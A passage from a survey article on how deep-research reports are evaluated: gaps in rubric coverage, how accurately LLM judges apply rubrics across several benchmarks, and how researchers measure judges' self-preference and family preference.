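Checkers can miss a false detail in a sentence even when they have read its source correctly. *DeepFact* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that lists Natural Questions among several sets of "multi-hop" questions, which require combining facts from several places. The model marked the sentence as supported because the cited paper does use Natural Questions, but a person marked it as wrong because those questions usually need only one fact.

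### What do fixed human-written rubrics miss?

Ben Avraham and colleagues criticise human-written rubrics for becoming outdated, but they didn't test one on their planted errors. The best evidence on what these rubrics miss comes from medicine. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took a model's answers to 500 questions from HealthBench, which has rubrics written by physicians, and planted one error at a time. The errors included wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented studies. This produced 1,921 pairs of answers, with each pair identical except for the error. Clinicians reviewed a sample, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

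The most common result was a tie on the rubric. If a tie counts as half a win, the original answer won 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were close to chance on a newer version of the benchmark, which has about two criteria per question instead of 11.

The rubrics were bad at catching some of the most dangerous errors. Clinicians agreed in every case that a wrong dose could change a patient's treatment, yet dosage errors were among the hardest for the rubrics to detect. If a criterion requires only that the answer recommend paracetamol, an answer that recommends a hundred times the right dose will pass. To catch that mistake, the physicians would have to anticipate it and write a criterion for it, and there are too many possible mistakes to list.

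Criteria that contain specific facts do help. When Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria from model-written rubrics in a related experiment, ties on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. This supports DeepResearch Bench II's decision to put the answers in the criteria. But errors that no criterion checks for are probably a bigger problem in research reports. A ResearchRubrics task has about 26 criteria for a report that can run to 7,500 words, so most of the report's claims have no criterion that would catch an error in them.

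Searching for evidence caught many of the errors the rubric missed. Farrow and colleagues took 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties and checked the claims against the web. The search flagged the planted error about 78% of the time, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody checked whether those claims were wrong, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

Fixed rubrics also become outdated when the facts change. ByteDance signed a deal for TikTok's American business in mid-December 2025. A rubric finished at the start of that month couldn't mention the deal, so it wouldn't reward a report for covering it or penalise one for omitting it. If a fact in the rubric later changes, the rubric penalises reports that correctly use newer evidence. *DR-Arena* (2026) makes this objection to fixed answers in general. Rubrics that name only topics avoid this problem,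 but they also accept outdated facts, as RACE did.

Rubrics also miss good content that nobody anticipated. A report gets no credit for raising an important risk that isn't in the rubric unless a general criterion happens to cover it. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a model compared different answers to the same question and added criteria to human-written rubrics, often about evidence, reproducibility and whether advice was practical. *DR Tulu* (2025) updates its rubrics throughout an agent's training, using the agent's latest answers to suggest new criteria. Drawing criteria from answers helps graders credit unexpected strengths but, as in *FinResearchBench II*, does little to catch content that every answer leaves out.

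### Separating support from truth, and comparing reports

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to address two problems, that supported claims can be false and that reports can contain unexpected content. The benchmark has 40 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics. Models drafted most of the 1,099 criteria from the original rubrics, and people revised them.

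When a claim could affect the grade, a model first reads the cited pages and decides whether they support it. The model then gives a separate verdict on whether the claim is true, and can search for other sources to do so. It can't go back and change the citation verdict, so finding a good source later doesn't make up for a bad citation. A page that won't load counts as insufficient material, not as a contradiction.

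One report on removing alcohol from wine describes a spinning cone column but cites a study of a different technology, GoLo, which works under different conditions. The check lowered the report's score on that criterion from 4 to 3 out of 5. Another task asks for research from before May 2024, and the check found that one report relied on a study from September 2024. A cut-off date like this is also a simple way to stop a fixed rubric from going out of date.

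For reasoning, synthesis and readability, the judge mostly compares two reports instead of scoring each one alone. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a task about Japan's elderly consumers. One report estimates market size and tests its assumptions, while the other examines different consumer groups. Both could satisfy a checklist, so the judge also considers which analysis does more to answer the question. The criteria are fixed in advance but allow for content that nobody predicted.

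CompareDR agreed with a human reviewer on 69 of 80 pairs of reports, compared with 51 for the tasks' original grading methods. But a model that only read both reports and picked one agreed on 67, so most of the gain seems to come from reading the reports side by side. Agreement stayed at 69 when source checks no longer affected the scores. The checks may still improve the grades, because the reviewer's preference doesn't show whether the claims are true. All the preferences came from one member of the project team.

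Wu and colleagues also altered 40 reports, making a better version, a worse version and a different but equally good version of each. They did this mostly by changing the analysis and presentation while keeping the facts. The original grading methods in this test were mainly human-written or expert-derived rubrics, and RACE was used on only six tasks.

| Method | Better versions recognised | Worse versions recognised | Equal versions recognised |
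|---|---|---|---|
| CompareDR | 32 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 26 of 39 |
| RACE on every task | 12 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 17 of 39 |
| Original grading methods | 21 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 6 of 39 |

This comes closest to testing human-written rubrics and RACE on the same planted flaws, and neither did well. Choosing at random among the three answers would correctly identify about 13 of the 40 worse versions. CompareDR was much better than RACE at detecting improvements but no better at detecting damage. The methods used different judge models, and the team set each method's tie threshold using the same reports, so small differences mean little.

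### Defects by method

In the table below, "tested" means researchers planted the defect and measured the result, and "inferred" means the result follows from how the method works. The column for search-based evaluators refers to DREAM.

| Defect | Human-written rubric | Closed loop without search | Citation workflow | Evaluator with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated facts | Misses them unless a criterion gives the current fact (inferred) | Mostly misses them after one year (tested) | Misses them if the cited page is equally old (inferred) | Catches most (tested) |
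| False claim with a matching citation | Misses it unless a criterion covers the fact (inferred) | Misses it unless the judge already knows the truth (inferred) | Misses it (tested) | Catches well-known myths (tested) |
| Claim that its own source contradicts | Usually misses it (inferred) | Usually misses it (inferred) | Usually catches it (tested) | Usually catches it (inferred) |
| Factual error that no criterion anticipates | Often misses it (tested on medical answers) | Often misses it (inferred) | Catches it only if the cited page disagrees (inferred) | Catches it if the claim is among the 30 and the web settles it (inferred) |
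| Weak or faulty analysis | Catches some (tested, with RACE on a few tasks) | Catches some (tested) | Misses it (inferred) | Catches most (tested) |
| Missing content | Catches what the authors listed (inferred) | Catches what the model listed (inferred) | Misses it (inferred) | Catches missing recent facts (tested) |

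## How accurately do LLM judges apply the criteria they are given?

Even a rubric that covers every important defect depends on the judge to apply it correctly. A judge can overlook a passage that meets a criterion, or give credit for a passage that only nearly meets it. How often judges make these errors depends heavily on what they have to decide.

### Checking one criterion at a time

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests most directly how accurately LLM judges apply criteria. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 1,615 items on deep research. In each, the judge gets a question, a report and one criterion, and decides whether the report meets the criterion. The reports average 7,100 tokens. People wrote or checked the criteria, which come from ResearchRubrics, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearcherBench, a set of questions about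 current AI science. Another 843 items test judges on the work of coding agents.

Two groups of annotators labelled every item without seeing each other's labels or any model's verdict. They agreed on 90.4% of the items (kappa 0.81), and the team went back to the reports to settle the rest.

The annotators marked 61% of the deep-research criteria as unmet, so raw agreement would flatter a judge that usually answers "no". Peng and colleagues therefore use *balanced accuracy*, the average of two shares: how many of the met criteria the judge recognises, and how many of the unmet ones. Always answering "no" scores 50%. These are the results for six of the 18 judges:

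| Judge | Format | Numbers | Facts | Logic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.6 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 95.7 | 94.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6 | 90.4 | 91.0 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 90.3 | 91.2 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.1 | 93.3 | 91.0 | 86.4 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.7 | 90.6 | 86.3 | 83.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7 | 51.3 | 52.2 | 53.4 | 51.6 |

The two groups of people scored 95.4 and 93.6 against the final labels, so Gemini was about as accurate as either. If anything, the comparison favours the people, because any mistake both groups made became the final label.

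Excluding Llama, which was barely better than guessing, the judges averaged 93.8 on format, 90.4 on numbers, 88.8 on facts and 87.8 on logic. It is easier to see whether a report has a table than whether it makes a particular causal argument. For facts, the judges checked whether the report contained the required fact. They saw only the question and the report, so they could not look up whether its claims were true.

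Peng and colleagues found that LLM judges make two main kinds of error. The first is accepting partial evidence. For example, one criterion required all the information in a report to fall within 2019–2023, and Gemini passed the report because its stated scope was that period, although some of its evidence was older. The second is adding a requirement to the criterion. One report described GitHub's filters for code that matches public code, but Claude failed it for not explicitly calling the filters a necessary safeguard.

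When grading deep research, Claude tended to be strict, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini were more lenient. The three models' mistakes overlapped by only 16.1% on average, so a panel of different models could probably correct many of them.

Asking one model several times helps much less. Taking the majority of three verdicts changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.9 points across six judges. If a judge has a probability $p$ of getting a particular criterion right each time, the majority of three is right with probability

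$$P_3 = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If a judge has probability $p$ of being correct on each independent run, taking the majority vote of three runs raises that probability from 0.9 to 0.97 when $p$ is 0.9, but lowers it from 0.3 to 0.22 when $p$ is 0.3. This is because voting makes the judge's usual answer more likely, even when that answer is wrong.

Changing the instructions didn't reliably help either. Telling the same six judges to be strict made four of them less accurate. Giving them two to four criteria at once changed accuracy by −6.5 to +2.3 points. These tests used only a fifth of the items, so differences of a point or two mean little.

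Disagreement between judges is still a useful warning. In Luan and colleagues' study of financial reports, when the three LLM judges disagreed, the three human analysts disagreed 60% of the time, much more often than when the judges were unanimous. But making judges agree more doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a way of clarifying criteria without human labels. Afterwards, the judges agreed more with one another, but they didn't agree any more with people.

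RuVerBench probably overstates how accurately judges apply ordinary rubrics, because its team removed criteria that were ambiguous, depended on personal preference or combined several conditions. About 6% of the original criteria were ambiguous or impossible to verify. Removing criteria may partly explain why the scores look so much better than the macro F1 of 0.72–0.76 in the original ResearchRubrics study, though that study also used older judges and a different measure.

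### Judging a whole report

Judges do much worse when they have to decide how good a long text is. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* introduces LongJudgeBench, which combines six datasets with outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens. The researchers tested seven models, one of them with and without extended reasoning, for a total of eight judges. For most datasets, accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge and people prefer the same output. The averages over the eight judges are:

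| What people assessed | No rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of DeepResearch Bench reports | 55% | 71% |
| Structure, presentation and bias in research reports | 42% | 48% |
| Structure of computer science surveys | 55% | 62% |
| Content of computer science surveys | 58% | 49% |
| Insight in clinical reviews | 52% | 48% |
| Whether a long answer reaches the correct result | 55% | 55% |

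A rubric helped judges assess structure but not content or medical insight. For the last row, giving judges the correct answer raised accuracy to 82%.

Scores below 50% don't necessarily mean that a judge was worse than guessing. The researchers counted it as an error if the judge called a tie and people did not, if the judge refused to answer, or if the text was too long for it.

This benchmark and RuVerBench tested the same models, so the gap between their results is mostly due to the task. Kimi K2.6 scored 92% on single criteria but agreed with people on only 72% of pairs of DeepResearch Bench reports, even with a rubric. People also find comparing whole reports harder. The experts who graded those reports agreed with each other on 68% of pairs, compared with 90% agreement between the two groups of annotators in RuVerBench. So a judge's lower accuracy on whole reports partly reflects disagreement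 among people about quality.

Some errors are harder to excuse because the judge gave high scores to responses that mostly missed the question. One user wanted to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose molecules might be oriented in different ways. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens on the software and its general use, with only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation, which was the point of the question. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while people gave it 5.87. Another user asked about a new communication method from Anthropic, and the response described an older one with a similar purpose. Qwen3-Max gave it 8.85, while people gave it 5.37.

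A specific criterion, such as "The report explains how to choose the field direction when the orientation is unknown", might have prevented the first error by making the judge look for the missing explanation. With "the report is comprehensive", the judge can count the other 12,000 tokens in the report's favour. The second error would be harder to prevent, because a judge that confuses the two methods could also confuse them when writing or applying a criterion.

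Accuracy fell with length on three of the datasets, but on DeepResearch Bench it was highest for reports somewhat shorter than the median, so length alone doesn't explain the errors. The order of presentation mattered more for some judges. Swapping the two clinical reviews in a pair reversed the judges' preference in 21% to 56% of cases, which means that order determined their choice in those cases. Methods that compare reports side by side should therefore run each comparison in both orders.

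### Can the wording of a criterion predict the verdict?

A judge is supposed to base its verdict on the report. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a judge grade small models' answers on HealthBench and ResearchRubrics, then trained a classifier to predict each verdict from the criterion's text alone, without seeing the answer. On HealthBench, the classifier's balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the answers. It also did better than chance on ResearchRubrics.

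Much of this predictability could be harmless, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Hardly any report will compare five independent cost estimates, while almost every report on TikTok's legal status will mention ByteDance. Someone who had never seen the reports could predict both verdicts. Words such as "fails" and "not" were also more common in criteria that the judge marked as unmet. Many of these criteria probably describe faults, and "unmet" is the right verdict for an answer without the fault. Training the same classifier on human verdicts would help test this explanation. If human verdicts were just as predictable, the wording would only be a guide to difficulty.

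Because difficulty could explain the result, Bagaria and colleagues ran two more tests. In the first, a model wrote two answers for each criterion, one meant to meet it and one meant to violate it. The judge gave the right verdict on both answers in 37.7% of 493 pairs. Coin tosses would get both right 25% of the time. The judge was right on about 60% of the individual answers.

The second test kept the answer the same and reversed the criterion. The judge changed its verdict in only 17% of cases for one model's answers and 32% for another's. But this test is less fair, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. An answer that never mentions seeing a doctor neither recommends nor discourages it, so a careful judge would mark both criteria as unmet. For the first model's answers, the judge marked both the original criterion and its opposite as unmet in 82% of cases.

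The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. Its 60% accuracy is far below that of current judges on RuVerBench, where even the newer Qwen3.5-9B scored 88.1. The study is good evidence against using a weak judge, but it doesn't show that a current judge would ignore the report.

People wrote all the original criteria in the study, so human authorship doesn't prevent a judge from reacting to the wording. Benchmark developers could easily check for this by having the judge grade an empty report, or a good report on a different subject. The judge should mark almost every positive criterion as unmet. Any criterion it marks as met is either too vague or getting credit for its wording.

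### Two validations by benchmark developers

Developers often report that their own judge agrees with people, but the details matter more than the overall figure. *DeepScholar-Bench*, by Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), asks agents to write the related-work section of an academic paper and compares the result with the human-written original. Eleven doctoral students in computer science made more than 300 annotations.

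| What the model decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Which of two sections is better organised | 71.4% |
| Whether a fact is vital or merely acceptable | 83.3% |
| Whether a reference is important | 65.9% |

Patel and colleagues call this strong alignment, which seems generous. Every figure in the breakdown of the first result is a multiple of one seventh, so 71.4% could be as few as five pairs out of seven, and 83.3% could be ten facts out of twelve.

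The third result rests on more than 130 annotations by people who had not seen the model's labels. They considered about half of the references important, but the model labelled only 52% of those as important. Kappa works out at about 0.32. Agents are scored against the model's list of important references, so many references that experts would consider essential earn them no credit.

The second and third results also measure how well the model chooses criteria, not how well it applies them. The same paper tests how well it applies them in a separate validation with over 400 annotations. The model agreed with people 70% of the time on whether a text contained a given fact, and 80% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. But agreement on important references was 82% in that validation instead of 65.9%, and Patel and colleagues don't explain the difference.

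In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) had three experts score 120 reports from Alibaba's Qwen agent. The researchers then revised the judge's instructions by hand until its scores came close to the experts' average. The remaining difference averaged 0.72 points for quality and 0.31 for redundancy, both on a scale from 0 to 4.

Fan and colleagues measured these differences on the same 120 reports they had used to revise the instructions, so the judge would probably do worse on new ones. An average difference of 0.72 is also fairly large, since the four commercial agents they later tested were only 0.61 points apart on overall quality (2.93 to 3.54). Averaging over 100 reports per agent removes much of the random error, but not a tendency to score one agent's style too high.

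The team also generated three new reports for each of the 120 questions and compared the judge's rankings with the experts'. They report an exact match of 61.11%, which can't be a share of 120 rankings because it would come to 73.3 of them. It equals 220 out of 360, so the team may have counted how many of the 360 reports the judge ranked in the same position as the experts, or compared the judge with each expert separately. Guessing would achieve 33% in the first case and 17% in the second, so the judge did much better than chance either way, but how much better is unclear.

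### Approving a grade is easier than giving one

Some researchers validate a judge by showing people its scores and asking whether they are reasonable. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the research agent DualGraph, reports 97.5% approval on this kind of check. That figure isn't comparable to the 66% to 83% in DeepScholar-Bench, which measures something different.

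Suppose an LLM judge gives three reports 8, 7 and 6 out of ten, and a person grading them blind would have given 7, 8 and 6. If that person were shown the judge's scores instead, they might well accept all three, since each is within a point of their own. The judge would then have 100% approval even though it ranked the person's top report second.

Yes/no verdicts have a similar problem. A judge may give a sensible explanation for marking a criterion as unmet and still have missed the paragraph that meets it. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to search the whole report. Blind grading requires that search, but a reviewer who is only approving the judge's verdict can skip it. The reviewer may also anchor on the verdict, as people do when they edit a model's draft rubric.

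*FinReasoning* (2026), a benchmark of financial analysis, had two experts check its LLM judge. They received the question, the correct answer, the model's answer, the rubric and the judge's output, which they marked as valid or invalid. Their agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa. But a high kappa wouldn't rule out anchoring, because seeing the judge's output could have swayed both experts in the same direction.

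Approval is much quicker than blind grading and still useful for finding obvious mistakes, but it can't establish how often a judge and a careful person would independently reach the same verdict. Blind grading in *RubricAtlas* produced 74.3% agreement with one judge. Approval rates should generally be higher than blind agreement rates, but the gap between 74.3% and 97.5% doesn't measure the size of that effect because the tasks differ.

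### What a 10% error rate does to a score

Most of the better judges in RuVerBench got between 5% and 12% of verdicts wrong, after balancing met and unmet criteria. How much this affects a report's score depends mainly on whether the errors cancel out.

Suppose a rubric has 25 equally weighted criteria and a report meets 15 of them, for a true score of 60%. If the judge gets 10% of its verdicts wrong, it makes 2.5 errors on average.

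If the errors are independent and equally likely on every criterion, the judge wrongly fails an average of 1.5 of the 15 met criteria and wrongly passes 1 of the 10 unmet ones. The expected score is 14.5/25, or 58%. The standard deviation is

$$\frac{\sqrt{25 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}}{25} = \frac{1.5}{25} = 6\%$$

so a single report could easily score 52% or 64%. Over 100 such reports, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.6 points.

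If the judge errs only by being too lenient, it passes an average of 2.5 criteria that the report doesn't meet, so the expected score is 17.5/25, or 70%. A judge that erred only by being too strict, at the same rate, would give an expected score of 12.5/25, or 50%.

| Type of error | Expected score | Spread for one report | Spread for an average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Independent, in both directions | 58% | 6 points | 0.6 points |
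| Always lenient | 70% | 5.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Always strict | 50% | 5.8 points | 0.6 points |

Each of the three judges gets 90% of verdicts right, yet their scores for the same report differ by up to 20 points. Adding more tasks makes each average more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 60%.

Rankings are more reliable than scores, as long as the judge makes the same kind of error on every agent's reports. Two agents with true scores of 60% and 70% would average 58% and 66% with independent errors, and 70% and 77.5% with the lenient judge, which passes a quarter of unmet criteria. In both cases the gap narrows but the order stays the same.

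A judge can reverse the ranking of two agents if it is lenient towards only one of them. Suppose agent A has a true score of 60% and writes long, polished reports that lead the judge to pass a quarter of its unmet criteria. Agent B has a true score of 65%, and the judge makes random errors on 10% of the verdicts on its reports. The judge's scores then average 70% for A and 62% for B, although B is better and the judge is right on 90% of verdicts for each. A judge that favours its own developer's models could cause the same reversal. A high overall accuracy doesn't rule this out, so developers should report false passes and false failures separately for each agent.

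## Does a judge favour its own kind of output?

A judge may be lenient towards one agent because of *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. *Family preference* is the same tendency towards outputs from related models, such as others from the same developer.

A model family can affect a report's score at five points. In the original DeepResearch Bench, Gemini was present at four of them.

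| Point of entry | How it could favour a family | Gemini's part in DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | They ask for what the family's models tend to include | Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them |
| Reference report | It sets a standard in the family's own style | Google's agent wrote it |
| Verdicts | The judge gives more credit in borderline cases | Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them |
| Graded report | It gains if it matches what the other parts reward | Google's agent came first |
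| Training reward | The agent learns what the judge likes | None, since the benchmark trains nothing |

### Overlap is not proof of bias

Bias could have produced the lead of Google's agent over OpenAI's (48.9 to 47.0), but Google's agent may also have written better reports.

The published scores fit both explanations. Suppose both agents' reports deserve 7.1 out of ten, but the judge adds 0.6 to anything Gemini wrote, so Google's report gets 7.7. If the reference report gets 8.0, the final scores are 7.7/(7.7 + 8.0), or 49.0%, for Google and 7.1/(7.1 + 8.0), or 47.0%, for OpenAI. An unbiased judge would give the same scores if Google's report deserved 7.7.

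Gemini doesn't always win on this benchmark. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 50.7 for GPT-5 with search tools and 48.8 for Google's agent. That doesn't rule out bias either, because GPT-5 might have scored higher with a neutral judge.

To separate bias from quality, researchers need blind expert scores for the same reports. The judge's lean towards Google is

$$(J_{\text{Google}} - J_{\text{OpenAI}}) - (E_{\text{Google}} - E_{\text{OpenAI}})$$

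where $J$ is the judge's average score for an agent's reports and $E$ is the experts' average on the same scale. If the judge puts Google's reports 0.6 points ahead and the experts do too, the lean is zero. If the experts see no difference, it is 0.6.

Even a lean of 0.6 might not be family preference. Gemini's reports were longer than ChatGPT's in Sharma and colleagues' tests, and judges from every family may favour long reports more than experts do. The test therefore also needs judges from other families, and only the part of the lean specific to the Gemini judge counts as family preference. Changing only the judge, as in the LongCat team's scores, would not remove any lean that comes from the criteria or references, so those need separate tests.

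Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, show why an outside standard matters. They had Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each judge their own answers against the other's on 500 questions, and used a panel of three unrelated models as the standard. The panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, Qwen preferred its own 52.3% of the time, and Llama preferred Qwen's 50.0% of the time. Measured against the panel, Qwen slightly underrated itself and Llama overrated itself by 4.5 points, though gaps this small could partly be luck. Without the panel, the two models' verdicts would have suggested mild self-preference by Qwen.

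Comparing win rates in this way can confuse guessing with self-preference, because a judge that guesses will choose its own answers half the time. If those answers should win only 10% of comparisons, the judge will appear to have 40 points of self-preference. Chen and colleagues measured 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen model and 2.1 for one with 28 times as many parameters. They conclude that larger models are less biased, but larger models probably also guess less.

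### Counting wrongly passed criteria

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a measure that avoids this problem. They take only the criteria that an output fails and count how many the judge wrongly passes. The self-preference ratio is

$$\frac{\text{share wrongly passed in the judge's own outputs}}{\text{average share wrongly passed in unrelated models' outputs}}$$

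If a judge wrongly passes 6% of the criteria that its own reports fail and 4% of those that other models' reports fail, its ratio is 6/4, or 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient towards all models, or that guesses, has a ratio of 1.

The ratio alone doesn't show how much scores change. If two reports each fail 10 of 25 criteria, this judge wrongly passes an average of 0.6 criteria in its own report and 0.4 in the other, a gap of 0.8 points out of 100. If it wrongly passed 60% and 40% of the failed criteria instead of 6% and 4%, the ratio would still be 1.5, but the gap would be 8 points.

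The study used 12 models as both writers and judges on three benchmarks. A program can check the criteria in IFEval, which tests instructions such as "no commas", and in LiveCodeBench, which tests whether code works. HealthBench's medical criteria are more subjective, so the team used the majority verdict of five large models from different families as the correct answer. These are the ratios for six of the judges:

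| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |

Objective criteria didn't eliminate self-preference. On code, most judges had self-preference ratios clearly above 1. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most of those differences could be due to chance. Some judges showed no self-preference, and on HealthBench the Llama models were stricter with their own answers than with other models' answers.

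On HealthBench, GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points out of 100, after adjusting for how lenient it was in general. Gemma 3 4B had the largest shift, at 10.9 points, but it matched the majority verdict only 71% of the time. Few benchmark developers would choose it as a judge, so GPT-5's result is more relevant. Gemma 3 4B also raised the scores of two larger Gemma models by 8.5 and 5.8 points, which suggests that it favours models from its own family.

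Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference on IFEval when judges compared two outputs side by side than when they checked criteria. But for research reports, showing the judge two reports together improved RACE's and CompareDR's agreement with people. RACE scores each report separately on every criterion, so the IFEval result may only partly apply to it.

### How can a ratio of 20 go with 97% accuracy?

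GPT-5 was the most accurate of the 12 judges on code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it had by far the highest self-preference ratio. Its own programs failed only 337 tests, and it wrongly passed 128 of those failures, or 38%. For unrelated models' programs, it wrongly passed an average of 1.9% of failures, so the ratio is about 20. The 128 mistakes are only 0.2% of the roughly 68,000 verdicts on all 12 models' programs, so an overall accuracy figure can easily hide them.

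The ratio is partly due to better programmers making subtler mistakes, which any judge is more likely to miss. When the team counted only tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, the ratio between those two fell to 5.5. The same comparison with Qwen 3 235B gave 12.3. A ratio of 20 is therefore probably too high, but GPT-5 was still much more lenient with its own code.

This leniency may come from repeated misreadings rather than a preference for its own style. If GPT-5 misreads a problem, it will write the wrong program, and it may misread the problem in the same way when it judges that program. Either cause would have the same effect on the score, but removing a preference for its own style wouldn't fix the misreadings.

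### Do related models help each other?

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied family preference separately from self-preference, since no model graded its own answers. They used models from four open families. Every judge compared every pair of candidates on 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders.

A common way to measure family preference is to check whether a judge prefers its own family's answers to other families' answers. But a Qwen judge may prefer Qwen's answers because they are better. Awuni and colleagues write the support that judge $j$ gives candidate $c$ as

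$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is the candidate's general strength and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support from this particular judge. Comparing candidates under one judge leaves $b_c$ in the result. Comparing judges on one candidate removes it.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other three | Corrected preference | Common measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
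| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |

The Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families equally, but on the common measure Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks unbiased. The measure mostly reflects how strong the candidates are, with a correlation of 0.95.

These were weak judges by current standards. They reversed their choice in 55% of cases when the answers swapped places, and the panel agreed with the human consensus on only 57% of items. The preference for related models is consistent across all four families, but its size may differ for stronger judges.

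### Does hiding the author's name help?

Tests with newer models also found self-preference. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from American physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

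| Model | Average place from itself | Average place from the others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

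All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, but the size of each model's gain isn't a fair way to rank them by bias. The other judges already placed Claude Opus 5 second on average, so it could gain only about one place, and it gained almost all of that. Random errors in judging also pull every answer towards the middle of the list, which helps a weak model. These errors could explain some of the effect for the two Qwen models but not for Opus or the GPT models.

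GPT-5.6 Sol's answers rank near the top or in the lower half, depending on the judge. The study can't yet show which judges are right because the physicians' blind review is incomplete. Sol may overrate its own answers, or the other judges may underrate them.

Models favoured their own answers, and hiding the names did not reduce this bias. On 200 questions, it was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them visible. The rubric also made little difference, since the bias was 1.26 places on 100 questions without one.

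A judge can probably respond to familiar writing without knowing who wrote it. Awuni and colleagues measured how well judges could predict each word or word fragment in an answer. On average, the judges gave about twice the probability to text from their own model family. Adjusting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. This is only a correlation, but it fits with the finding that hiding the writer's name doesn't prevent the bias, since the style remains.

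### Using human scores to correct the bias

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use regression to separate quality from bias. In simplified form, the score a judge gives is

$$\text{score} = a_j + \beta_j H + \gamma_j\,[\text{own output}] + \lambda_j\,[\text{same family}]$$

$H$ is the average human score for the output, $a_j$ is how generous the judge is in general, and $\beta_j$ is how closely its scores follow human ones. Each term in brackets is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so $\gamma_j$ measures self-preference and $\lambda_j$ measures family preference.

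Suppose people rate two outputs at 0.5 each, and the judge has $a_j = 0$, $\beta_j = 0.8$ and $\gamma_j = 0.25$. The judge scores another model's output at 0.40 and its own at 0.65. Subtracting 0.25 from the score it gives its own output removes the advantage.

The team applied this to nine models' answers to 596 prompts, with three human ratings of each answer for every quality assessed. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own outputs more harshly than others'. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models. Most averages were between 0.9 and 1, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be only 0.02 apart, which was about the size of the self-preference.

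This method would suit research reports because it needs human scores for only a sample of them. But it assumes that, apart from self-preference, judges and people have the same preferences. If a judge scores long reports higher than people do and also writes long reports, the regression will count some of that preference for length as self-preference. The correction also becomes less reliable when the agents change, because it is based on the old agents' reports.

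### Evidence from cited reports

Most of this evidence comes from short answers and code. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. Its pipeline uses documents to write criteria for cited reports, as questions with acceptable answers. A model summarises each document and writes up to six questions about it. The pipeline then merges questions that mean the same thing and uses a classifier trained on human-written questions to select the best 20 for each topic.

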